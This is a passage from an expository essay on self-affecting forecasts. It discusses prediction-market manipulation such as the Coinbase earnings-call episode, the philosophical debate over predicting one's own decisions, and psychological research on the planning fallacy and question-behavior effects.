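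When two traders are equally cautious, each keeps working to influence the event until the cost of a little more effort is proportional to the gap between their own estimate and the price. If the optimist ends up with an estimate of 40% and the pessimist with 10%, the model gives a price of about 21 cents. The gaps are about 19 and 11 percentage points, so the optimist makes more effort. If the cost of extra effort rises in proportion to the effort already made, the pessimist's effort cancels about 61% of the optimist's.

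Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, for two such traders, the combined effort helps the project when the price is below one half and hurts it when the price is above one half. The Brier loss had the opposite effect on the analyst, who gained by moving her chance of finishing away from one half. In the traders' model, the price is still a usable forecast because it includes the effect of their efforts. But a manager who opens the market only to learn about the project also changes the project.

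Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied real markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous maker of basic materials. The markets beat the companies' experts at all three firms, with average squared errors up to 25% lower. Their main flaw was an optimistic bias in Google's prices, which shrank over time.

In a 2013 draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz traced Google's optimism to markets on whether projects would finish on schedule, the outcomes its employees could affect most. Project members and their friends made about 10% of trades and tended to bet on good results. The evidence doesn't fit outcome manipulation very well. If staff had bet on punctual completion and then made sure of it, those contracts would have paid off more often than their prices implied, but they paid off less often. Sabotage could have produced that pattern, but the people best placed to commit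 it tended to bet on success.

Employees may have been trying to impress management with a high price, or just overconfident. The draft has some evidence for overconfidence. New hires traded more optimistically than others, and when Google's share price rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes traded 3 to 4 percentage points above their usual level. Google spent only $10,000 a quarter on prizes, about $25 to $100 per active trader, so nobody had much reason to delay a product for the money, though larger prizes might have changed how employees behaved.

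The prices could also affect projects when nobody was manipulating the market. One Google executive told a company meeting that the market had correctly predicted for six quarters that the company would fail to fill a senior post. The company changed its plans for the job and filled it that quarter.

### Five words on an earnings call

Public markets now offer contracts on events that one person can easily bring about. In a "mention market", people bet on whether someone will say a particular word in public. On October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a quarterly earnings call by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law reported in *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) that these words were part of an $84,000 betting market.

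Coinbase CEO Armstrong told listeners that he had been following the bets, according to Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Integrity Questioned As Coinbase CEO Reads Markets*. He then listed the words that traders were betting on, which immediately decided those bets. Traders had exchanged more than $80,000 on Kalshi and about $4,000 on Polymarket. He later wrote that it had been fun and spontaneous. Fortune (2025) reported that the episode set off a discussion among cryptocurrency users online, and asked whether market manipulation was funny.

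The amounts were small for a company like Coinbase, but the case shows how little effort this kind of manipulation can take. The engineer who delays a launch gives up her bonus and may lose her job, but an executive loses nothing by saying "Web3", so even a few contracts would be enough motive. An assistant who knew about the list beforehand could also have profited, although he would have been trading on inside information unless he had suggested the words himself.

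### Rules for people who can decide the outcome

Exchanges differ in how they treat such trades. Brattle's *Should Prediction Markets Allow Trading On Nonpublic Info* (February 2026) reported that Kalshi more explicitly forbade trading on important non-public information and supported new regulations to limit it. Brattle thought Polymarket might offer more opportunity for such trades, because its identity checks were less strict and outsiders had difficulty tracing trades to individuals. Brattle also doubted whether exchanges could reliably catch informed traders by monitoring themselves.

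The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main US regulator for these contracts, cleared Polymarket to accept US residents in 2025, ten months after FBI agents raided the home of the company's founder. Cornerstone Research's *Regulation of Trading in Prediction Markets* describes later CFTC enforcement and an emerging "exchange-first" model, which relies on exchanges to act before the regulator does. Members of Congress were already pressing sports leagues and betting companies for stronger safeguards when Armstrong read out his list.

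A rule against insider trading doesn't necessarily cover someone who controls the event. In the stock market, the classical theory of insider trading rests on an insider's duty to the company's shareholders. Prediction contracts have no shareholders, so according to Cornerstone Research, the law relies on the theory of *misappropriation*, which covers people who trade on information they had a duty to keep confidential. This theory fits an employee who trades after reading a secret memo about a delay. It fits less well with a politician who bets that she will drop out of a race and then does so, because she made the plan herself. Cornerstone Research treats people who can influence outcomes as a separate group from corporate insiders and government staff. A rule for this group would have to address a trader's power over the outcome as well as how she got her information.

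### Whether to allow such trades

Supporters of insider trading argue that it makes prices accurate sooner. Blockworks' *Let insiders trade* says that insiders have the best information and that markets should be willing to pay for it. Suppose a candidate privately decides to withdraw and bets that she will. The price rises before she announces her decision, so people who follow the price can infer that her withdrawal has become more likely. As Sethi notes in *Guessing Games*, anyone can see Polymarket's transactions, even though the exchange doesn't know who holds most accounts. Some people search these records for likely insiders and copy their trades, which can make the price adjust faster.

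This argument works only if the candidate has already made up her mind. If she is undecided and sees withdrawal contracts selling for 10 cents, she has a financial reason to buy them and withdraw. Onlookers see the same purchase in both cases, so they can't tell whether she had already decided or now has a motive to withdraw.

Copying also gives her a way to profit without withdrawing. Suppose she buys at 10 cents, other traders copy her, and the price rises to 60 cents. She sells to them and makes 50 cents a contract. She then buys the opposite contract for 40 cents and stays in the race, which earns her another 60 cents. The total of $1.10 is more than the 90 cents she would have made by withdrawing, and her trades have made the price less accurate. If people come to expect this trick, they will have less reason to follow insiders who do know something.

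Ordinary traders bear much of the cost of manipulation. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a contract whose payout depends on the price in another market, which a manipulator can affect with a late purchase. She and an ordinary buyer pay the same price for the contract, but it is worth more than that price to her and less to him. He loses even if he never trades with her and doesn't know that the other market exists. His loss is larger than her gain, so the manipulation leaves the two of them with less money in total.

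People outside the market can lose far more. The engineer who makes $900 by delaying a launch might cost her firm a million dollars. The firm could let its staff hold only contracts that pay out if the project succeeds. These would work like a bonus for finishing, which is consistent with a principal-aligned rule. But an engineer who expected a delay could then only sell the contracts she held or decline to buy more, so the firm would learn less from the price about its troubled projects.

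A public exchange usually can't use this remedy, because its customers don't agree on which outcome is good. It could instead limit how many contracts a person may hold. A limit of 400 contracts would leave the engineer with no reason to give up a $500 bonus, as long as she couldn't open a second account under another name. But no limit above zero would remove the incentive for an executive who can bring about the outcome by saying one more word before hanging up.

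## Predicting an action and deciding on it

An executive who holds a contract on whether he will say "Web3" doesn't need to estimate how likely he is to say it, because he can decide. Some philosophers conclude that while he is still deciding, he can't have a probability for what he will do. If they are right, the analyst may have no probability to report when her manager asks about her chances while she is still deciding whether to work late.

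### One sentence, three meanings

Suppose the analyst tells her manager, "I will finish by Friday." She may be making a prediction, which she should be able to support with evidence, such as having finished eight of her last ten documents on time. A colleague could make the same prediction about her from the same evidence. She may instead be stating an intention. If the manager then asks why, she will give a reason for finishing, such as the client needing the document for a meeting on Monday. Or she may be making a promise, which gives the manager the right to hold her to it.

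When an employee tells her manager that she will meet a deadline, she may be making a prediction, stating an intention, or making a promise. If she misses the deadline, her prediction was false, she didn't carry out her intention, or she broke her promise. She can drop an intention if something more urgent comes up, but only the manager can release her from a promise. A probability makes sense only for the prediction. If she said "I promise, with 70% probability", the manager wouldn't know what he was entitled to expect.

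In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes predictions from decisions by the questions they answer. Two players may both expect to lose a match, but for different kinds of reasons. One has answered the question of whether she will lose, because she sees that her opponent is better, while the other has answered the question of whether to lose, by deciding to throw the match to save her strength.

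Predicting an action, even with certainty, can't take the place of deciding on it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him that it will make him decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. He can be sure that he will walk, but to walk intentionally he still has to decide to, for a reason that favors walking. Similarly, an analyst who has decided to do no work and then puts her chance of finishing at zero is announcing a decision, even if her manager records it as a forecast.

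### The argument from betting

The slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that someone choosing between actions doesn't give any of them a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she doesn't give them probabilities at all. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) defends the slogan against Rabinowicz.

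The strong thesis also covers events that depend on the analyst's choice. Suppose she has a 0.8 chance of finishing if she works late on Thursday and no chance if she goes home. Putting her overall chance of finishing at 0.56 would imply a probability of 0.56/0.8 = 0.7 that she will work late. If she can't assign a probability to working late, she can't assign an overall probability to finishing either. She could still say that her chance is 0.8 if she works late.

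Wolfgang Spohn argued for the strong thesis in 1977. As Rabinowicz reconstructs it, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To have a probability for an event is to have a fair betting rate for it. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200, her probability is 90/200 = 0.45.
2. An agent who is choosing whether to do something can win any bet that she will do it, by doing it.
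3. Whether she accepts the bet therefore depends on whether her net gain is large enough to make that action her best option. The ratio of price to payout doesn't matter.
4. So no betting rate is fair, and she has no probability for the action.

Suppose going home on Thursday is worth $4 more to the analyst than working late, and a colleague offers her bets that she will work late.

| Price | Payout if she works late | Betting rate | Net gain from winning | Does she buy? |
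|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 67% | $5 | Yes, and works late |
| $4 | $6 | 67% | $2 | No |
| $95 | $100 | 95% | $5 | Yes, and works late |
| $1 | $4 | 25% | $3 | No |

The first two bets have the same rate, but she buys only the first. She also accepts a rate of 95% and refuses one of 25%, which would make no sense if she were betting on rain.

Levi reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Suppose the colleague offers her a bet that pays $10 if she goes home, which she prefers to do anyway. She can buy the bet at any price below $10, go home and make a sure profit, and at $10 she breaks even. Her fair betting rate is therefore 1, and if probabilities are betting rates, she must be certain that she will go home. Levi also holds that an action isn't open to someone who is certain she won't do it. Going home would then be her only option, and principles of rational choice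 would have nothing left to rule out. To avoid this, he denies that she should assign a probability to either action.

Spohn doesn't say it is contradictory for someone making a decision to assign probabilities to her own actions. She could have a figure in mind as long as she didn't use it to value bets or options, but he thinks it would be useless to her. He also argues that people choose the action they like best, however likely they are to choose it. White's *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* illustrates this with someone deciding whether to get out of bed. Suppose she treated the fact that she will probably stay in bed as a reason to get up. If it persuaded her, it would no longer be true that she would probably stay.

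### Belief without betting

The first premise is the easiest to reject. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. But if a bet paid him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would expect to be awake at five in the morning, pounding his pillow. The bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure, but he had a probability before anyone offered the bet. Rabinowicz likewise concludes that probability measures how strongly someone believes something, and that betting rates reveal this only when the offer of a bet doesn't affect the belief.

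Tiny stakes can reduce this interference. In the table, no gain below $4 changes what the analyst does. Suppose she is undecided about working late, thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she will, and can buy a bet that pays 10 cents if she does. She might pay up to 7 cents for it and then deliberate almost exactly as before.

This is a better reply to Spohn than to Levi. Once she knows she prefers to go home, she can win a 10-cent bet on going home as surely as a $10 one, so her fair rate is 1 at any stake. Tiny stakes therefore help only while she doesn't yet know which option she prefers, which is often the case when someone is deliberating. As Hájek points out, she may be certain that she will choose rationally and still need time to find out which choice is rational. He also thinks a rational person can doubt that she will be rational when the time comes. Someone who is certain he won't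 drink a shot of petrol with dinner is still able to drink it, so certainty doesn't remove an option in the ordinary sense.

Rabinowicz objects that Levi's argument shows only that the analyst would buy the bet and go home as a package, not that she would buy the bet on its own. For example, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi answers that the analyst can be sure of carrying out the package if she controls both parts of it, and that if she doesn't control what she does next, she is predicting it rather than choosing it.

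Levi's answer works if the analyst decides on the bet and the action in a single step. If she buys the bet at five o'clock and decides at six whether to go home, she may well be unsure at five what she will do. But going home is then a later choice, and Levi allows people to predict their later choices. So even on his view, she can assign a probability on Monday to working late on Thursday.

Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not give her a reason to do either. She agrees to a price and a payout before she knows whether she will be the buyer or the seller. Suppose the payout is $10 if she works late and the price is $7. If she thinks the probability is 0.5, buying is worth −$2 to her and selling is worth $2. If she is cautious and judges the deal by its worse side, she will refuse. She will accept only if she thinks the probability is 0.7, when both sides are worth zero. But the method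 requires her to have no idea which side she will get. Rabinowicz admits that this is so rare that he doesn't recommend the method as a practical way to measure beliefs.

### What such a probability could be for

People use beliefs about their later actions. Someone who expects to ignore an alarm clock beside the bed puts it across the room. If the strong thesis is true, these beliefs must disappear when the person starts to decide. Suppose the analyst thinks on Monday that she has a 0.7 chance of working late on Thursday. The thesis implies that she loses this probability when she starts to consider the question on Thursday afternoon, although she has learned nothing that counts against it. Hájek argues that this conflicts with the usual view that people should change their probabilities only in response to evidence.

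The philosopher James Joyce accepts that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is bad reasoning, but he doesn't think preventing it requires banning people from assigning probabilities to their own actions. The expected-value calculation weights each outcome by its probability if the person takes the action, so the action's expected value is the same whether she thinks she is 10% or 90% likely to take it.

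Joyce also thinks that an agent's will is evidence for her about what she is going to do. Hájek develops this idea in arguing against the philosopher Huw Price, who holds that the agent has no such evidence from her own point of view. Someone deciding whether to work late or go home may notice that she is leaning slightly towards going home, which no onlooker can see. If a colleague at the next desk can estimate her chances of working late, it seems odd to deny that she can too, since she knows more.

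These estimates may also be useful. Rabinowicz suggests that people can save time by giving little thought to options that look unattractive and that they are unlikely to choose. Hájek describes philosopher Brian Skyrms's theory that deliberation consists of revising such probabilities. The agent starts undecided, works out which options look better than her current mix of options, raises their probabilities, and repeats the process until the probabilities stop changing.

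Liu and Price (2018), in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, argue that disputes over whether people can assign a probability to an action while deciding whether to take it are often only about words. They can't if a probability is defined as a disposition to bet, but they can under a trivial extension of that model. This seems right about belief, but it doesn't help a manager who wants to reward forecasts, because a scoring rule is itself a kind of bet. Even if an analyst has a good probability for her own action, paying her according to it can change the action.

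The earlier calculations about effort don't depend on who is right, because they use only the analyst's chance of finishing under each plan. The strong thesis matters when the manager asks her for an overall chance of finishing before she has chosen a plan.

### Telling someone what he will do

A prediction can also conflict with free choice when no one is betting. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, imagines a machine that predicts with 99% accuracy what people will do next. Bob likes to prove predictions wrong. If he hears that he will do something with a probability of 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if he hears a lower figure, he does. The machine predicts him well as long as he doesn't see its answer, but no figure it could show him would be correct.

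Askell traces the conflict to three assumptions that can't all be true: that some procedure can accurately predict the result of every process, that Bob has a procedure that always produces the opposite of the prediction he receives, and that someone can feed the first procedure's prediction into the second. Computer scientists resolve a similar conflict in the halting problem by concluding that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Askell thinks we could accept a similar limit for people. Even someone with full information about Bob couldn't always predict him correctly, which isn't very surprising when the prediction affects what he does.

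As with the officials in the epidemic example, there is no self-fulfilling forecast for Bob because his response jumps at 50%. If he tossed a fair coin whenever he saw a forecast of 50%, that forecast would be correct, but Askell assumes that he never chooses at random.

The researchers can still know what Bob will do after he sees 90%, provided they don't tell him. So the example limits what others can correctly announce to him, but it doesn't show that he can't have a private belief about his own action. Askell also notes that Bob may be unable to defy his own predictions. If he can't help predicting correctly between forming an intention and acting on it, he never gets the chance to do the opposite. But if he enjoys defying his own predictions, they can give him a sensible reason to act differently, so Joyce's defense doesn't settle this case.

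### Predicting one's own failure

White describes a friend who has come into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that home repairs would be a better use for it, but insists that he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. The prediction may be right, but he is treating his own conduct as something to predict when it is up to him. White compares this to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, a failure to take responsibility for oneself.

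The philosopher Berislav Marušić calls this *epistemic evasion*, using evidence to settle a question one should settle by deciding. White thinks this charge is too broad. Suppose a man knows that he usually ends up saying something cruel when he phones his mother. He doubts that a resolution to be kind would last through the call, so on Mother's Day he emails her instead. He can have this doubt and still accept that on the phone he would be choosing his words and would be to blame for them.

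But a prediction of failure can serve as an excuse. In another of White's examples, Pierre knows a friend's embarrassing secret and is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to let it out sooner or later, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular.

White compares three courses of action in each case. For the man who emails, the best would be to phone and be kind, and the worst would be to phone and be cruel. For Pierre, the best would be to keep the secret for good, and the worst would be to betray it for no benefit. Both choose something in between. White allows this only if the reasons for the best course don't already outweigh the reasons for preferring the middle course to the worst. Sparing the mother's feelings is also a reason to phone and be kind, so the man may act on it. Popularity was a reason for Pierre to tell the secret, but loyalty outweighed it, and predicting that he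 will be disloyal doesn't change that. White calls this an *anti-opportunism constraint*, because it stops people from using their expected failings to gain something they would otherwise have to give up.

Hieronymi starts from cases in which people predict that they will do the right thing. Suppose a woman is considering adopting a child. A close friend is sure that she will, and she trusts the friend's judgment, so she is confident that she will adopt. But she hasn't decided yet, because she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. She can stay confident as she comes to see them that way. If this description is coherent, people can even be certain of a choice while still making it, contrary to the weak thesis.

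On Hieronymi's account, the trouble comes when people predict that they won't do what they think they should. They can look for a way to avoid the bad decision and, if there isn't one, settle for the next-best result. But they should choose the next-best plan for reasons they would act on if they could rely on themselves. This requirement also rules out Pierre's reasoning. Even a good plan leaves some disunity, because they have to plan around their own later decisions as if someone else were going to make them.

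On both accounts, it is reasonable for a gambler who predicts that he will relapse to hand over his money. Suppose he gets paid on Friday, the track is open on Saturday, and his rent is due on Monday. He gives his wages to his sister until Monday. Ideally, he would keep the money and not bet. But he hands it over to protect the rent, and protecting the rent is also a reason not to bet, so he meets White's condition. On Hieronymi's account, the gambler has found a way to avoid the decision he expects to regret.

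Even a small chance of relapse can be enough reason for him to hand over the money. Suppose keeping it and staying away from the track is worth 100 to him, handing it over is worth 80 because he can't spend it at the weekend, and keeping it and gambling is worth −500. If p is his chance of relapsing when he keeps the money, keeping it is worth 100 − 600p on average. He does better to hand it over if p is above 1/30, or about 3%.

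If he reasoned instead that the money would be gone by Saturday night anyway, and so went to Friday's races to enjoy himself, he would fail both tests. His prediction doesn't make enjoyment a good enough reason to risk the rent.

He still has decisions to make after handing over the money. On Saturday he can phone his sister and ask for it back, or borrow from someone else. Hieronymi reads Sartre's own example of a gambler as a warning about this. The gambler treats his decision to stop as if it had settled his future, when he has to keep to it himself.

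White's constraint may be too lenient about preparations that make failure easier. He gives the example of Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack because she will probably start again and cigarettes are expensive. Saving money is compatible with quitting, so the constraint doesn't rule out keeping the pack, even though it makes quitting harder.

The gambler faces the same problem if he keeps his membership at the track. Suppose rejoining would cost him $100, and his chance of relapsing is 60% if he keeps the membership and 55% if he cancels it. Canceling would cost him $55 on average and make him five percentage points more likely to stay away. On expected value alone, he should cancel if staying away is worth more than $1,100 to him. White isn't sure whether this kind of calculation is enough. He leans towards thinking that a person committed to stopping should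 give priority to the plan most likely to succeed, and treat the consequences of failure as secondary.

The sister may also ask the gambler to promise that he won't bet. Hieronymi thinks Pierre, who expects to reveal his friend's secret, shouldn't promise to keep it. By the same reasoning, the gambler shouldn't promise to stay away from the track if he expects to go. He can promise to bring her his wages on Friday, and tell her how likely he thinks he is to gamble them if she returns them early.

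## When a forecast of one's own action is informative

When the gambler tells his sister that he will probably bet his wages, she learns what to expect if she gives the money back early, but not whether he could stay away from the track if he tried, or whether saying so has made him more likely to go.

A manager who asks for a forecast may want to know any of these things. Suppose three analysts each say they have no chance of finishing a document by Friday, and none does.

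| Analyst | Chance of finishing after the forecast | Chance if nobody had asked for a forecast | Chance with her best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who idles to get a perfect score | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Nora, who had already decided to do other work | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Eve, who doesn't have the skills | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three forecasts were perfectly accurate. If the manager only has to tell the client whether to expect the document, any of them is enough. If he is wondering whether to stop scoring forecasts, he needs to know what each analyst would have done without a forecast: Ruth would have had an 80% chance of producing the document, and the other two would have produced nothing. If he is deciding who needs training, he needs to know that Eve can't do the job and that Ruth and Nora can.

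He can't work any of this out from their scores, because the report and the outcome are the same in all three cases. He would have to change something, for example by not asking for a forecast in some weeks or by paying more for finished work.

### When the work matters more than the score

A forecast is a better guide to ability when the forecaster has little reason to change her conduct for the sake of her score. Take the analyst who values the document at 10 and the effort at 4, and who fails on purpose if she gives the score enough weight. Suppose now that the manager doesn't know her best chance of finishing, q. She tries if

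10q − 4 > w·q(1 − q).

For each accuracy weight w, there is a lowest value of q at which trying is worthwhile. The forecaster reports q and tries if q is above that value, and reports 0 and idles if it is below.

| Accuracy weight w | Lowest best chance at which she tries |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 30 | 83% |

If w is 10 and she reports 0.7, the manager can infer that she will finish with probability 0.7, that this is the best she can do, and that she would have tried without a score. If she reports 0, he can infer only that her best chance of finishing is below 63%. She might be hopeless at the job, or she might have a 60% chance and be someone who would have tried without a score.

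The manager can make a report of 0 more informative by lowering w. But a lower w also gives the forecaster less reason to think carefully about the number, so the manager can't set w to zero and still expect a good forecast.

If the forecaster can guarantee failure, she is more tempted to do so when much of the outcome depends on luck, because luck raises the Brier loss she can expect from working.

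Limiting how much the forecaster can raise or lower the chance of finishing makes her forecast more informative. If a colleague would take over whenever she idled, the chance of finishing might be 0.6 without her effort and 0.7 with it. An honest forecast would then be within 0.1 of the right answer to any of the manager's questions, and she could reduce her expected loss by at most 0.03 by changing how hard she works. But the manager would learn mostly about the team and little about her.

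### How late people finish

These calculations assume that the analyst knows her own chances. Most people who predict when they will finish something are too optimistic, even when they know that similar projects have run late. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*.

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honors thesis and asked when they would submit it. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. In two further studies, students predicted when they would finish school assignments and everyday jobs, such as fixing a bicycle, and later reported when they had finished. The correlation in the table measures how well the predictions separated the quicker students from the slower ones, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The average times cover only work that students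 eventually finished.

| Work | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honors thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% | 0.77 |
| School project planned for the next week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% | 0.36 |
| Other job planned for the next week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% | 0.48 |
| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% | 0.81 |

The thesis predictions were biased but still useful. On average, the theses took about 1.6 times as long as predicted, but students who gave later dates did finish later. A supervisor who knew about the bias could therefore have corrected for it, much as Soviet planners could correct for a cautious target.

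However, the right correction varies a lot. The projects planned for the next week took about 1.8 times as long as predicted, and those planned for the next two weeks took about 1.2 times as long. A teacher who applied the thesis correction to the two-week projects would have expected them to take almost ten days, when they took seven. To correct a person's forecast, a manager therefore needs a record of that person doing similar work.

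Asking for a pessimistic forecast doesn't solve the problem. The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. Their average answer was 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date. The worst-case predictions were off by 23.2 days on average, compared with 22.6 for their best guesses.

The students were also overconfident. For school projects planned for the next week, they were on average 74% sure of finishing by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. Forecasting 74% for every project would have given an average Brier loss of 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

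The students may have been optimistic because they wanted to look good. To test this, Buehler and colleagues told some of them that the study was about the accuracy of predictions and that they would have to report their completion times a week later. They told the others only that the study was about student activities. Both groups were equally optimistic, which suggests that they believed their predictions. But nobody gained or lost money by being accurate, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts that affect pay. In at least one later experiment, people who made their predictions anonymously reportedly showed no optimistic bias, so the wish to impress may still matter in some settings.

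A forecast may also add little to what the listener already knows. Among the 62 students whose projects for the next week had a deadline, the correlation between deadlines and completion times was 0.82. For all the school projects in that study, the correlation between predictions and completion times was only 0.36. Even in the study where students predicted best, completion times correlated more strongly with deadlines (0.91) than with predictions (0.81). A teacher who knew when the work was due could have predicted when it would arrive without asking the students. The students might still have known something that the deadline didn't reveal, but finding out would require analyzing deadlines and predictions together.

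When students thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans for the work, 7% were about their past experience, and 3% were about what might go wrong. In a further experiment, the optimism disappeared when Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their past experience with the prediction. Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, likewise found that people predict their own behavior better when they consider how often they have done something before and what sort of person they are.

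A manager who distrusts an analyst's forecast of when she will finish her work could ask one of her colleagues instead. But people asked to predict someone else's completion time overestimated it, while those predicting their own underestimated it. The colleague has no reason to flatter the analyst and makes more use of her past record, but knows less about her plans.

The wording of the manager's question also matters. *Intention Behaviour Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites an analysis of 422 studies in which the average correlation between people's intentions and their later behavior was 0.53. That is strong for psychology, but it leaves more than two thirds of the variation in behavior unexplained. According to research cited in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015), people's predictions match their later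 behavior more closely than their intentions do. A likely reason is that people stating an intention think mostly about whether they want to do something, while people making a prediction also consider whether they can. The manager should therefore ask the analyst whether she will finish rather than whether she intends to.

### When asking changes the answer

In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman showed that making an inaccurate forecast of one's own behavior can bring the behavior closer to the forecast. He asked some students to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and about half said they would. When students were later actually asked to collect, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with only 4% of those who had not.

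The students' forecast was nearly 20 percentage points higher than what they did, and about 45 points higher than what they would have done if Sherman had never asked. He called such errors "self-erasing". Researchers can find out what would have happened without a forecast by leaving some people unasked and comparing the groups, as this experiment did.

Many researchers have since made this comparison, and most have found much smaller differences. Wood and colleagues combined 116 published tests of the *question-behavior effect* and found that asking people about their intentions or predictions changed their behavior by 0.24 standard deviations on average. An effect of this size would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 60%. The effect was larger among students and for things that are easy to do and that people approve of. Sherman's experiment asked students about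 a good cause, which favored a large effect.

The true average may be smaller still. In a commentary on that paper, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compare its result for health behavior, 0.29, with the 0.09 they found in their own review of 33 randomized trials. An effect of 0.09 would raise a share of 50% to about 54%. Part of the gap arises because the two reviews classified health behaviors differently. When Rodrigues and colleagues sorted their trials in a similar way to Wood's team, their estimate rose to 0.14. Wood's team also included non-randomized studies, whose groups may have differed from the start.

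Both teams found signs that researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones. This effect is particularly prone to that bias because researchers often test it as a small addition to another study and don't mention it if they find nothing. Researchers can guard against this by registering a trial before they run it. The only preregistered trial in the review by Rodrigues and colleagues found no effect, and neither did two large later trials, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation.

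It is also unclear why asking people about an action would change what they do. One theory is that the question brings their attitudes to mind, so that they act on them. Another is that it reminds them of the gap between what they should do and what they have done, which makes them uncomfortable. A third is that imagining an action makes it easier to do later. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these theories, although they had to test them indirectly, for example by having raters judge how uncomfortable people were likely to feel.

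These studies compare people who answered a question with people who didn't, so they don't show whether a higher forecast leads to better performance than a lower one. Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010), in *Finishing on time*, tested this in four experiments. They used *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered, to lead some people to predict early completion and others late completion. They then recorded when people started or finished the work.

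Predicting an early finish led people to finish sooner if they could do the task in one sitting, but not if it took several sessions. Buehler and colleagues conclude that a prediction helps people get started but has less effect as a long project goes on.

The analyst's document takes most of a week. An optimistic forecast on Monday may get her to open the file sooner, but these experiments suggest that it won't do much to help her finish by Friday. If so, the manager can treat her forecast as a guide to what would have happened without it, as long as he doesn't reward her for accuracy or send help in response to it. He should be more careful with a one-hour task, because the forecast itself may help her finish on time.

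### Forecasts that reassure the speaker

People may give misleading forecasts even when nobody else is listening. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes a doctoral student who had little to show for about six years of work but told her friends that she would complete her dissertation within the year. When one of them replied that she would never finish, she threw her sherry in his face.

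Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think people can't observe all their own beliefs directly, so they infer some of them from what they say and do. The student may have said she would finish partly to convince herself. She may also have known her prospects were poor and said it anyway, because admitting that she wouldn't finish would have been strong, unwelcome evidence that she wouldn't.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 doctoral students will finish on schedule. All 50 say that they will, and so do 45 of the others. Because nearly everyone says "I will finish", the statement carries little information. Hearing it raises the chance that a student will finish from 50% to only 50/95, or about 53%. The other five students say "I won't finish", and all of them are correct.

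The pessimistic statement is credible in this example because people hate making it. An analyst who cares only about her Brier loss may be glad to make it, since she can then do nothing and get a perfect score. Her manager can still believe she won't finish, but he can no longer conclude that she was unable to.

When a factory manager's bonus depends on beating his own estimate, a high estimate is more informative than a low one. A low estimate could come from a manager with a bad factory or from one with a good factory who wants a figure that is easy to beat. In general, a forecast is most informative about ability when it goes against what the forecaster was tempted to say, so the listener has to know what that temptation is. If an analyst's forecast affects her bonus, her reputation and her chance of getting help, her manager may not know whether she is more tempted to forecast high or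 low.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested their theory on 85 Princeton students who couldn't read Korean. The students first classified each of 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or "female-like", earning two cents whenever they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. They then saw the same characters in a different order. This time they had to guess the answer before each character appeared and classify it after seeing it, again for two cents each time they were right.

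Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that looks female to her. She can admit that the guess was wrong or decide that the character looks male. Calling the character male can't make the guess correct, because the earlier group has already settled the answer, and it makes her classification more likely to be wrong.

The students also competed for $40 bonuses, which went to the three with the most accurate classifications in one group and the three with the most accurate guesses in the other. The second group therefore had more reason to want to believe they had guessed well.

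| | Bonus for classifying well | Bonus for guessing well |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an earlier classification to agree with the guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Changed an earlier classification to disagree with the guess | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Difference | 6.6 points | 14.8 points |

Students favored their own guesses in both groups, and the bias was more than twice as large when the bonus depended on guessing. If they had just been inconsistent, they would have changed their minds in each direction about equally often. The 30 students with the strongest bias were the most accurate in the first round, at 66.2%, but their accuracy fell to 62.8% in the second.

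Students with a moderate bias became more confident after giving an answer that agreed with their guess, but those with the strongest bias did not. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that the most biased students had noticed they were agreeing with themselves too often to trust the agreement, but the experiment didn't measure what students were aware of.

Keeping a forecast private removes the temptation to impress other people and stops them from reacting to the forecast. But if this theory is right, the forecaster may still want to give herself good news.

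### Hiding the numbers and checking them

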